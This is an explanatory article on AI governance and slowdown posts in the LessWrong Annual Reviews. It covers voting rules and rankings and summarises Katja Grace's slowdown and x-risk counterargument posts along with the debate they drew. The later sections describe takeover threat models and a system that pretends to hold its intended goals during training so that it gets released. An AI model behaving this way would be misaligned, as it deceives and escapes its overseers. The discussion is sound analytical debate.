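# AI governance and slowdown posts in the LessWrong Annual Reviews

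## How does the LessWrong Annual Review work, and where did governance and slowdown posts place?

LessWrong is an online forum about clear reasoning and, increasingly, about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, founded it in 2009, and the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure now runs it. Its readers include much of the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who work on catastrophic risk from AI. The community's main concern is existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of the future's value.

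Each winter LessWrong holds an Annual Review, in which users nominate posts from an earlier year, write retrospective comments on them and vote to rank them. Posts also collect karma, a running score from ordinary upvotes and downvotes, but much of it arrives in the first days after publication. In the Review, users judge posts with about a year's hindsight or more.

Two posts by Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, placed in the top 20 of the 2022 Review, which judged posts from 2022 and ended in early 2024. "Let's think about slowing down AI" (December 2022) finished 4th. It argues for treating slower AI progress as a serious option. "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (October 2022), which sets out gaps in the usual argument that advanced AI poses an existential risk, finished 18th.

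### Nomination, review and final vote

The rules have changed little from year to year. *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, which announced that year's round, divides the process into three phases over eight weeks, starting on 4 December 2023.

In the first two weeks, users nominated posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needed two of these votes to advance. Only users who had opened accounts before January 2022, the start of the year under review, could vote.

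The next four weeks were for reviews, which are special comments that assess a post in retrospect. The organisers suggested that reviewers consider how the post had affected their thinking and actions, whether its claims were accurate, and whether some part of it was testable. They also encouraged authors to review their own posts. Posts with at least one review went on to the final vote, and the rest dropped out, however many people had nominated them.

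In the final vote, which took up the second half of January 2024, users gave each post a score. A vote of 1 meant that the post was good, 4 that it was important and 9 that it was extremely important. Users could also vote against a post. Stronger votes cost disproportionately more:

| Strength of vote | Cost in points | Cost per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 45 | 5 |

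A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. LessWrong calls the system a modified form of quadratic voting, in which the number of points a vote uses rises roughly with the square of its strength. Each voter had 500 points, enough for eleven votes of strength 9 or fifty of strength 4. If a voter used more, all their votes shrank in proportion. The design lets people express strong feelings about a post but leaves them less say over everything else.

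A voter's influence depends on karma. In the first Review, of posts from 2018, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Later rounds let in everyone with an old enough account but gave users above that threshold three times the weight, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. Since the 2023 Review, a user's votes have counted in proportion to the strength of their ordinary "strong" upvote, which grows slowly with karma. Most long-standing users get a multiplier of 8 or 9, and a few get as much as 14.

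The weighting can decide which post wins. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports that voters as a whole put microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid-19, far ahead of everything else, while users with 1,000 or more karma preferred a draft report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. So a high place in the Review mostly reflects the opinion of the forum's established members. This matters for AI posts in particular, since the two groups differed over one.

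A user commenting on the review-phase post of *The LessWrong 2022 Review* raised a different worry. AI had become the site's dominant topic, and AI posts competed with all others in a single ranking. People who read LessWrong only for AI, or only for other subjects, had a reason to give every post in the other category a −1, which used little of their voting budget. Mass voting of that kind would have produced many negative totals, but 161 of the 168 posts in the final vote ended above zero. The growth of the AI readership is harder to discount, because an AI post in 2022 had a larger interested audience than one in 2018, whatever its quality.

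### What winning posts receive

For the first three Reviews, LessWrong printed the best posts as sets of books. It sold many thousands of them, but each year's set took four or five months of staff time and lost money once the team counted that labour. There was no book for 2021 or 2022. Instead, the team built a page on the site for the top 50 posts of every year (kave, 2024, *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*), which it later renamed Best of LessWrong. The page sorts posts into six categories, including separate ones for AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety. Winning posts also get their own artwork and buttons linking to their reviews.

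The important cutoff is 50th place, because posts that make it get lasting promotion to new readers, while those just below are only listed on a results page.

LessWrong has also paid authors in some years and reviewers in others. In the 2022 Review, it gave prizes of $50 to $200 for 31 reviews.

### The 2022 results

LessWrong users published 5,330 posts in 2022. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 579 of them received a preliminary vote, 363 received the two votes they needed, and 168 also got a review and reached the final vote. The review requirement eliminated more than half of the posts that had enough votes. Users wrote only 227 reviews, or about 1.4 for each post in the final vote.

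The 333 voters cast 5,007 votes. The 121 voters with 1,000 or more karma cast 2,801 of them. Those votes had triple weight, so they made up roughly four-fifths of the voting power, if they were about as strong as everyone else's before weighting.

The table lists ten posts on AI strategy and governance, defined broadly to include posts on how large the risk is and on how the organisations that might manage it work. The results page numbers posts from zero, so the places here are one higher than the numbers there.

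| Place | Post | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Argues that humanity will probably not survive advanced AI, and that people should still work to improve the odds without resorting to desperate schemes. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. |
| 4th | "Let's think about slowing down AI" | Katja Grace | Argues that people worried about AI have dismissed slowing it down too quickly. |
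| 6th | "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Lists standards, such as trustworthy leadership and tight security, for any project building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. |
| 18th | "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" | Katja Grace | Looks for weak points in the standard argument for existential risk from AI. |
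| 20th | "Safetywashing" | Adam Scholl | Warns that companies can pass off ordinary AI work as safety work, much as polluters "greenwash". |
| 22nd | "Nonprofit Boards are Weird" | Holden Karnofsky | Explains why nonprofit boards, which hold great formal power, often use it badly. |
| 29th | "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like" | lc | Argues that people who expect disaster should try to persuade AI researchers to stop advancing the technology. |
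| 72nd | "High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies" | Raymond Arnold | Asks what AI companies could learn from organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. |
| 88th | "'Pivotal Act' Intentions" | Andrew Critch | Criticises plans for one AI developer to take some drastic step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. |
| 127th | "AI coordination needs clear wins" | Evan Hubinger | Argues that people seeking cooperation on AI risk need concrete, visible successes to build on. |

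Seven of the ten posts reached the top 50. Voters do not seem to have favored a single position. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" is close to despair about humanity's chances, while "Counterarguments" questions whether the case for alarm is sound, and both placed well. Two posts that the table leaves out fit the same pattern. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" came 1st overall, and "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, came 3rd.

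Posts about cooperation between AI developers did worse. Critch's finished 88th and Hubinger's 127th, far below posts that addressed the AI safety community about its own outlook and options. Both still got further than the roughly 97% of the year's posts that never reached the final vote.

*The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists the top 20 posts after the nomination phase. Between then and the final vote, Grace's slowdown post rose from 9th to 4th, and her "Counterarguments" fell from 12th to 18th. Other posts moved further, including "Simulators", a theoretical post about what kind of thing a language model is, which dropped from 3rd to 15th, and "The shard theory of human values", which dropped from 15th to 49th.

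There is little evidence that the reviews caused these changes, even though the review phase came in between. Ranks in the middle of the list are noisy. After the first Review, the organisers estimated in *2018 Review* that the ranking was accurate to within about ten places, because a few moderately strong votes from two or three people could move a post that far. They thought posts at the very top were unlikely to move much. The typical post in that round had 17 voters, while posts in the 2022 Review averaged about 30 votes each, so the later ranking may be somewhat steadier. Even so, a slide from 12th to 18th is too small to show that anyone changed their mind about "Counterarguments", though the slowdown post's place near the top is more secure.

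Ranking by karma would have produced a different order. The containment post by lc had more karma than Grace's slowdown post but finished 25 places below it. Gaps like this have been common since the Review began. After the 2018 vote, a commenter calculated a correlation of 0.36 between karma and Review score, or 0.43 without one outlier. Another noticed that the relationship looked fairly strong up to about 150 karma but was unclear above that, so karma did little to predict how the most popular posts would rank against each other. The organisers welcomed the weak correlation, calling it a sanity check in *2019 Review* because a vote that reproduced the karma ranking would hardly be worth the effort.

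It is less clear why karma and review rank diverged for these two posts. The containment post appeared in April 2022, the same month as "Death With Dignity", when the mood on the forum was unusually dark, and that may have raised its karma. Grace's post came out in the last days of December and was not quite a year old when nominations opened, so voters may have remembered it better. Both explanations are guesses, but the figures do show that the slowdown post's high rank was not a by-product of its popularity at the time.

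### Governance and strategy posts in other years

The AI posts in the early Reviews were mostly about technical questions. Of the 75 posts in the 2018 vote, 20 were about AI, and Pace's *2018 Review* lists the ten of these that scored highest. "Embedded Agents", on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 1st overall. None of the ten was about government policy or the conduct of AI companies. The closest were Paul Christiano's "Arguments about fast takeoff", on how suddenly AI might transform the world, and an annual guide for donors to AI safety organisations. The top 15 for 2019 had no governance post either, although "What failure looks like", Christiano's description of how humans could lose control of AI, came 1st.

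In *2020 Review Article*, a user sorted the well-supported posts for 2020 into seven groups, including economics, history and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). Governance did not have its own group.

By 2021, the top 50 included many AI forecasts and scenarios. "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story about AI progress, came 9th in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. Critch's "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", on how competing companies and AI systems could together cause a catastrophe that none of them intended, came 20th. Posts directly about what to do ranked lower. "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions", a conversation about whether any available plan could work, came 58th, and "How do we prepare for final crunch time?", on preparing for the last years before transformative AI, came 116th.

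The jump came in 2022 and held in 2023. The 2023 Review had 408 voters, the highest turnout of any round up to 2024, and five posts on strategy or governance made its top 50. The author names below come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, with real names where they are well known.

| Place | Post | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | "Statement on AI Extinction" | Dan Hendrycks | A one-sentence public statement, signed by heads of AI companies and prominent academics, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. |
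| 6th | "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Calls for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI systems. |
| 32nd | "'Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment' is organizationally hard" | Raymond Arnold | Argues that a company planning to advance cautiously, using its AI to help with safety, would need rare discipline to stick to the plan. |
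| 37th | "Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI" | Peter Barnett | Asks companies that consider AGI dangerous to explain in public why they are building it. |
| 50th | "Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk" | Zuko's Shame | An account of meetings with staff of the US Congress. |

Grace also made the top 50 again, with "We don't trade with ants" in 41st place. The post disputes the idea that superhuman AI would have as little reason to trade with people as people have to trade with ants.

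Responsible scaling policies were the subject of the year's main argument about company policy, but the four posts about them that reached the final vote ranked low. These policies are commitments by AI companies to put specified safeguards in place before they build or release more capable systems. Anthropic's own policy, posted by an employee, came 152nd; Hubinger's defence, "RSPs are pauses done right", came 158th; a more sceptical discussion came 176th; and an attack, "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", came 210th. Posts for and against the policies both placed near the bottom, so disagreement with the policies cannot explain the low rankings. Voters may have found the posts too specific to events at the time. One call to stop AI development also ranked low. "OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down" came 138th, more than 130 places behind Yudkowsky's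 article, which made much the same demand.

Whether the share of governance and slowdown posts grew depends on which posts are counted. A count limited to posts mainly about how AI companies, governments or the AI safety community should act would exclude "Counterarguments", which is about the size of the risk, and "Nonprofit Boards are Weird", which is about boards in general.

| Review | Posts in the top 50 on what to do about AI | Highest place |
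|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | – |
| 2022 | 5 | 2nd |
| 2023 | 5 | 5th |

On this count, the share rose from zero to a tenth in one year and then stayed level. A looser definition would add a few borderline cases to each year, such as Critch's post on multipolar failure in 2021 or a 2023 proposal for how AI companies should treat the welfare of their systems. The numbers are too small to support much of a trend beyond the rise between 2021 and 2022. That rise fits the change in what people were writing, because few prominent LessWrong posts before 2022 argued about slowing AI.

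Turnout fell back in the following round. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports 363 voters and 671 nominated posts, out of 4,826 published in 2024. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes at length about AI risk, took 1st place and had six posts in the top 50. The next round will cover posts from 2025. On the usual calendar, nominations will take place in December 2026 and results will follow in early 2027.

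## What does "Let's think about slowing down AI" argue, and what did readers object to?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people who fear extinction from AI should start from a strong "probably" on slowing it down and think hard before they rule the idea out. In her experience, they had mostly ruled it out without much thought. She does not claim that slowing AI is right. She "could go either way" on whether any attempt in the near term is a good idea, though her tentative guess is yes.

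Grace also objects to a double standard. She says people in the AI safety community spent about fifteen years trying to design a superhuman AI they could trust with the world, and were enthusiastic about tackling such a hard problem. But when someone suggested slowing AI, they treated the difficulty of coordinating many people as reason enough to drop the subject. Grace wants the same ambition for both projects, since she thinks it is far from obvious that slowing AI is harder.

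She counts three things as slowing down AI:

- reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as a fall in funding would;
- shifting effort away from the work that leads most directly to danger, for example if researchers and funders left very large models for other projects;
- halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which could mean forever if a system is dangerous by nature.

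Most of the actions she lists are undramatic. People could decline to work on AI, persuade funders to stop paying for it, publicise the risks, restrict the supply of computer chips, or get companies to agree in advance on when they would pause. She suspects that many people stopped thinking about the topic because they pictured either terrorism or an impossibly good world treaty.

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, agreed with many of Katja Grace's points but thought they did not match the title. He would define slowing AI as reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys the systems. Several of her examples, such as sharing best practices or releasing systems more cautiously, may not do that, and some were already happening. He thought many of her arguments were for AI policy in general. When another reader suggested that cautious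 releases would slow progress anyway by cutting funding, he answered that progress had depended only loosely on releasing the most powerful systems, and that cheaper computing, for instance, owed a lot to video games. If Brundage is right, a precedent for safety rules is weak evidence that anyone can slow AI progress.

### The case Grace was answering

The blogger Scott Alexander had set out the case against a slowdown in August 2022, in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried as an episode. He begins by imagining oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community", whose members go to the same parties and sometimes change sides. He wrote that AI safety really worked like that, because the people making AI more powerful and the people trying to make it safe belonged to the same social world.

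Grace takes three objections from his post. The first is that a slowdown led by the AI safety community would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, so less careful rivals would build advanced AI first. The second is that a worldwide agreement could prevent that but looks very hard to reach. The third is that campaigning against AI progress would betray friends at AI companies, whose goodwill helps keep safety on the agenda there.

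### Restraint and coordination

Grace thinks much of the pessimism rests on an assumption that people will build any technology that is valuable enough. As counterexamples, she lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She notes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have also barely pursued genetically modifying humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

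Commercial pressure to develop a technology can be weak even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology.

Readers questioned how well the examples apply to AI. One pointed out that countries had held back nuclear power while the development of nuclear weapons met comparatively little resistance. An AI slowdown could likewise deprive people of medical and economic benefits while work on military systems continued. Another argued that new technologies are easier to restrict than entrenched ones. Governments could restrict genetically modified crops at little immediate cost, but the whole economy already ran on fossil fuels. By that reasoning, AI becomes harder to slow as more businesses depend on it.

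Grace argues that coordination need not involve a world government or even a treaty. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because it is in almost nobody's interest. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, though many people find them beautiful, because it would look strange. Some norms of public speech survive because people fear punishment for breaking them, or for failing to punish others who do. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, then spreading accurate information might do much to discourage people from building it, as it does with eating sand. Stigma could also help, and so could similar laws that countries pass separately.

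A LessWrong commenter objected that companies choose whether to build a system 1% better than the last one, not whether to build a deadly AI or nothing. Most such steps bring better art or science and kill no one, and nobody knows which step would be fatal. Even if 99 companies recognised the fatal step, the hundredth could still take it. On this view, a halt requires either every company to be cautious or an authority able to stop the most reckless one.

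Another reader doubted this reasoning because it seemed to imply that governments could fix the economics of nuclear power by relaxing the rules 1% at a time. The reply was that a 1% change in regulation is about as hard to pass as a 10% change, whereas research organisations produce small improvements in AI by default.

The objection seriously weakens the comparison with sand, which works only if people can recognise the harmful option. It applies less strongly to a limit agreed in advance, which could be set well below the suspected danger point. But such a limit would also block some safe steps, and the companies giving up the profits from those steps would have to accept it.

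### Is AI development an arms race?

People who fear that a rival will win if one side slows down are treating AI development as an arms race. Grace examines that idea with three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build or pass, and building lowers a player's payoff by 1 unit.

In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the suicide race, both players lose 10 if anyone builds. The "safety-or-suicide race" combines them: if anyone builds, disaster follows with probability *p* and both players lose 10, and otherwise the arms-race rules apply. Her rules give one player these expected payoffs:

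| The player's situation | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race, *p* = 0.5 | Safety-or-suicide race, any *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds alone | 9 | −11 | −1 | 9 − 20*p* |
| Passes while the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 | −1 − 10*p* |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, scoring 9 instead of 0 if the other passes and −1 instead of −10 if the other builds. Both therefore build and end up with −1, though both would have scored 0 if both had passed. In the suicide race, passing is always better. Even if a rival builds, the disaster is coming anyway, and building too only lowers the player's score by 1 more.

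In the third game at *p* = 0.5, each player does best by copying the other. If the other player passes, passing yields 0 and building yields −1. If the other player builds, building yields −6 and passing yields −10. Both passing and both building are stable outcomes, but the players are much better off if both pass.

Grace's payoffs determine where one kind of game turns into another, though she does not calculate the thresholds. If the other player passes, building is the better choice when 9 − 20*p* is greater than 0, so when *p*, the chance of disaster, is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better when −1 − 10*p* is greater than −10, so when *p* is below 0.9. Building is therefore always the better choice when the chance of disaster is under 45%, and never when it is over 90%. In between, a player should copy the other.

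To copy the other player, a player has to guess what they will do, and near the bottom of that range a little distrust can start a race. At *p* = 0.5, a player should build if they see more than a 20% chance that the other will. At *p* = 0.7, the threshold is about 71%. This supports Grace's suggestion that players who want the peaceful outcome should communicate instead of just holding back and hoping.

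She stresses that she made the numbers up, and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. Treating extinction as worse makes players less willing to start a race but no less willing to join one. If each player loses 100 in a disaster instead of 10, building when the other player passes is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 8%. The upper threshold, for building when the other player also builds, stays at 90%, because a player who passes still faces the disaster and also loses out if it doesn't happen.

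The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. With her original payoffs, a player who used that estimate for *p* would always build. With the larger loss, the lower threshold falls within the 5–10% range.

Grace also built a more detailed spreadsheet model. Each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities (work that makes AI more powerful), and some of its safety work also helps the other side. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future for a while. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely than the player to waste a success. In the model, the player does best by putting all its effort into safety, though she thinks most people would expect racing to be the better choice. This reduces the player's chance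 of finishing first from 50% to zero, but that loss is outweighed by the benefit of bringing the rival halfway to full safety.

That result depends on the rival using safety research done elsewhere. Friends Grace had argued with doubted that it would, and thought a rival with worse values might make those values permanent. Grace calls her models flawed and claims only that they make the case for racing less obvious.

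A LessWrong commenter raised a more basic objection to the games, arguing that the payoffs did not describe how the people in charge saw their situation. The commenter said that policymakers and AI researchers mostly considered the risk speculative, expected large gains from AI and feared their rivals, and that some thought a permanent Chinese dictatorship was a greater danger than an AI revolt. Players act on the probability of disaster, *p*, that they believe in, so people who think disaster is unlikely are in an arms race even if the true probability is 95%. The games therefore make persuasion more important, as Grace's remark about spreading good information implies.

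Another reader found it odd to discuss arms races without mentioning the most obvious precedent, the Manhattan Project. The project went ahead even though some of its scientists had worried that a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere.

### Betrayal, and who "we" are

Grace quotes the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Others called such a campaign "defecting" against friends, using the game theory term for breaking off cooperation.

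Katja Grace argues that campaigning to slow down AI should not be called "defection" against AI researchers. She says most of them do not want to destroy the world, and many agree that the risk is serious, so urging caution is in their interest too. She also argues that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. If the worry is that AI companies would retaliate, she thinks people should say "we might get punished", which describes the consequence without implying that the campaigners have done something wrong.

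The objection also assumes that "we" are the AI safety community. Even if AI researchers would feel betrayed by that community, many people outside it have a stake in the outcome and could act. Grace argues that people who say the United States cannot slow down because of China make a similar mistake. If the US would agree to a mutual slowdown, China is in an excellent position to propose one, and someone could tell people in China so. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and the exchanges were much like those with Americans.

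Her reply answers the moral objection better than the practical one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had read a draft, expected a slowdown to hit careful companies hardest. If a public campaign led to limits on the computing power of companies building AGI, for example, the limits might apply to companies that admit to that goal and employ safety teams, but not to those that dismiss the risk and say they are only building powerful tools. He also thought he could do more good by spending his limited time on making AI safe. A commenter made a related point about the whole community, arguing that safety research makes no enemies and so is a better use of money if doubling its speed costs less than halving the speed of AI progress.

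Sharmake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quoted Shah's points and mildly opposed a slowdown, but accepted most of Grace's individual arguments.

### Can outsiders understand the risk?

Grace thought the risk was easier to explain than the AI safety community supposed. She could not remember ever having trouble discussing it with strangers. A make-up artist had given her a long speech about the dangers of advanced AI, and a taxi driver in Santiago had readily agreed with her. She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

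Jeroen_W, another commenter on the copy of *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had the opposite experience, with friends and relatives who seemed to think he was crazy. Andrew Critch, whose own posts on cooperation appear in the Review results, agreed with Grace. He had been explaining the risk to drivers and academics since about 2017 and found that they understood it easily, but he said LessWrong users reacted badly when he suggested working with such people. Others called this criticism unfair because all work in AI governance depends on the idea that outsiders can understand the problem.

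Readers also debated whether governments act on dangers they understand. Sceptics cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Its risks are easy to grasp and a pandemic had just killed millions, yet governments were still funding it. One reply was that the US had already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, a costly and disruptive step with no equivalent in virus research.

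The commenter who had criticised the payoffs also argued that public worry may be too weak to change anything, since people worried more about climate change and nuclear war, yet fossil fuel production and nuclear arsenals continued. The commenter said that President Obama's scientific advisers had looked at the case for AI risk and set it aside because the threat was not immediate. The commenter concluded that stronger evidence had to come first, and that AI companies would be more willing to pay for research to produce it than to stop work. Another user replied that opposition to genetically modified food had been weaker than concern about climate change but had still slowed the technology.

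Nobody in this exchange had good data. The anecdotes suggest that many people can follow the argument, but people can follow it without wanting their government to give up economic growth because of it. Grace herself says most people do not seem to consider AI the world's most pressing problem.

### Clumsy rules and short delays

Some opponents of a slowdown feared that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules. Grace replies that slowing a broad field takes little understanding, just as breaking a car takes less knowledge than making it run well, and that regulators slow fields by accident all the time.

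This holds for slowing things in general, but a badly aimed rule might still speed up the dangerous part of AI development. One commenter guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would switch from building larger models to finding better algorithms. Grace also argues that opposing AGI is no more anti-technology than opposing radioactive toothpaste. Indiscriminate rules fit awkwardly with that argument, because a society that wants to choose good technologies over bad ones needs rules that treat them differently.

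Others thought any delay would be too short to matter. Yudkowsky had written that if the leading companies held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace suspects that regulation and public distaste often delay a technology for much longer, but she argues that even a year or two would be valuable. Safety research would continue, and international relations might improve and make an agreement possible. Public opinion can also shift quickly, as it did about Covid-19 in February 2020, so a one-year delay might lead to several more years of delay.

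Shah argues that delay has its own danger. While companies hold back, chips and algorithms keep improving, which creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and know-how that allows a sudden jump in capabilities later. A misaligned AI that arrived after such a jump would be able to take over more easily.

Another commenter preferred to prepare now for a slowdown later. The commenter argued that a year in which safety researchers could experiment on advanced systems might be worth ten years with the systems of 2022, and that governments would be more ready to act after a frightening demonstration. But the commenter acknowledged that some research takes a fixed amount of time however many people work on it, because researchers have to discard bad theories before they find better ones, and that this would favour starting early. Grace had listed several arguments of this kind in the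 post, including saving any delay for later. She found them plausible but knew of no decisive analysis, and thought most of them could go either way.

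## What does "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" argue, and how has it held up?

How much people should give up to slow AI depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), published two months before Grace's slowdown post, sets out the usual argument for existential risk from AI and lists sixteen gaps in it. Grace drew the argument from many conversations and some reading, without surveying the literature, and acknowledged that other writers might already have filled some of the gaps.

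### The basic case

The argument has three steps. "Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are useful to their owners, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. There are also "coherence arguments", which hold that an agent with conflicting preferences does badly by its own standards and so has a reason to make itself more consistent.
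2. Their goals will probably be so bad that the future they bring about is worth no more than an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values, or how to give a powerful system any particular goal. Most goals also give a system some reason to want control over everything, since resources help with almost any project.
3. Systems with bad goals will take control from humans, either quickly through overwhelming ability or gradually by gaining money and power.

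After each objection, Grace adds a short sketch titled "What it might look like if this gap matters", which describes a world with advanced AI where the argument has failed at that point. In the first sketch, AI systems trade shares, make films and try to make Walmart profitable, but none of them builds nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains. Readers can compare the sketches with events as AI develops.

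### Goal-directedness

The first objection is that "goal-directed" has more than one meaning. The most dangerous kind of goal-directed system is a utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores highest on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Maximizers can conflict even when their goals look harmless. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree to make red cubes, but they would compete for energy if it were scarce.

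No physical system is a perfect maximizer, because the calculations are too hard. Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat and ends with a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She thinks there may be many useful systems that make some outcome much more likely while acting less like maximizers than humans do. Her example is a robot that runs on a huge number of "if X, then do Y" rules. It could tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

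Buyers might even prefer such systems. If a maximizer with slightly wrong goals is catastrophic, a weaker one should cause smaller unpleasant surprises that customers will notice. Grace expects the market to settle on a moderate level of agency, though probably more than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers.

She also doubts that a system trying to become more consistent will always succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict and lowers the value it places on oranges to match pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences still run in a circle.

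Her second objection is that the abstract argument can't show whether the pressures toward goal-directedness are strong enough to produce the amount needed for disaster. Those pressures have finite strength, and both that strength and the amount needed are unknown.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, answered the whole group by saying that narrow systems that do not optimize "can exist but won't matter". Jenner and Treutlein (2022) gave a fuller answer in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. Instead of requiring utility maximization, they call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective. The danger then depends on how hard the objective is. A system can drive a car across town without being dangerous. But a system that achieves something all of humanity has failed at, such as preventing every disease, must almost by definition find a new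 approach, and many new approaches involve gaining resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder. For example, a modest AI may be enough to win an election until the other party has the same system.

This is a good answer to the example of the house-tidying robot, which could not do anything of the kind. It is less convincing for objectives like proving a theorem, where a system can find a completely new method without acting on the outside world. Jenner and Treutlein also accept that people will not knowingly build systems that cause disaster, but they worry that the harm could stay hidden, or that safety methods could work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

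*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, another reply on LessWrong, treats weakly goal-directed systems as a first generation. It argues that an AI that can rewrite itself will keep doing so until it sees nothing left to fix, and by then it should be consistent. The post concedes that if many such systems build their successors gradually, buyers' demand for reliability could counteract this tendency.

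One of Grace's sketches has not held up well. In it, most demand is for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. AI companies have since turned language models into agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, which makes it harder to argue that most demand will continue to be for tools. But an agent that finishes a long task is not necessarily a maximizer, so her first objection still applies.

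### Learning faces and learning values

The second group of objections concerns whether an AI's goals would be so bad. "Human values" covers a range, because people differ and even one person might reach different conclusions after long reflection. An AI whose values fall inside that range may be no worse to have in charge than another human. Some values outside the range may also be tolerable, since incentives make even very bad people behave acceptably most of the time. Grace concludes that the important question is how close an AI's values need to be to human values.

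She thinks training might get quite close to the intended goals. More data reduces ordinary errors, and humans also seem to learn their values partly from examples. The exception is a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the intended goals so that people will release it. Its real goals could be almost anything, and she does not claim to rule out such a system.

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile. If a designer left out just one component, such as boredom, the AI might fill the future with a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that the same reasoning would make human faces fragile, because a face without a nose is obviously wrong, yet image generators don't leave out noses. She shows eight generated faces that were not cherry-picked, and they look normal. A child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose, much as an adult listing human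 values from memory might forget boredom, but systems that learn from large amounts of data make different mistakes.

Soares was unimpressed, replying, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". This started a long dispute about what the comparison should be. The face generators were trained as pairs of networks, one that produces images and one that estimates whether they are real. One commenter took a generator, set its random input to the most typical value and got an ordinary human face. Others answered that this tested the wrong network, because an AI pursuing a goal looks for whatever its evaluating network scores highest, and the image that a face-scoring network scores highest may look nothing like a face. Similarly, someone who wants to write a superb essay needs to be able to recognise superb essays as well as produce typical ones.

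Defenders of Grace's analogy said that image generators did not work this way and that agents might not either. A person looking for love, for example, does not search for whoever would most strongly activate the concept "great relationship" in their brain.

The disagreement is about how future AI systems will choose what to do. Faces are a fair comparison if the systems mostly imitate good human behaviour, but Soares's comparison is better if they search hard for high-scoring plans. One reason to expect search, given by Jenner and Treutlein, is that developers who want superhuman performance have no examples of it to imitate, so they have to optimize for something.

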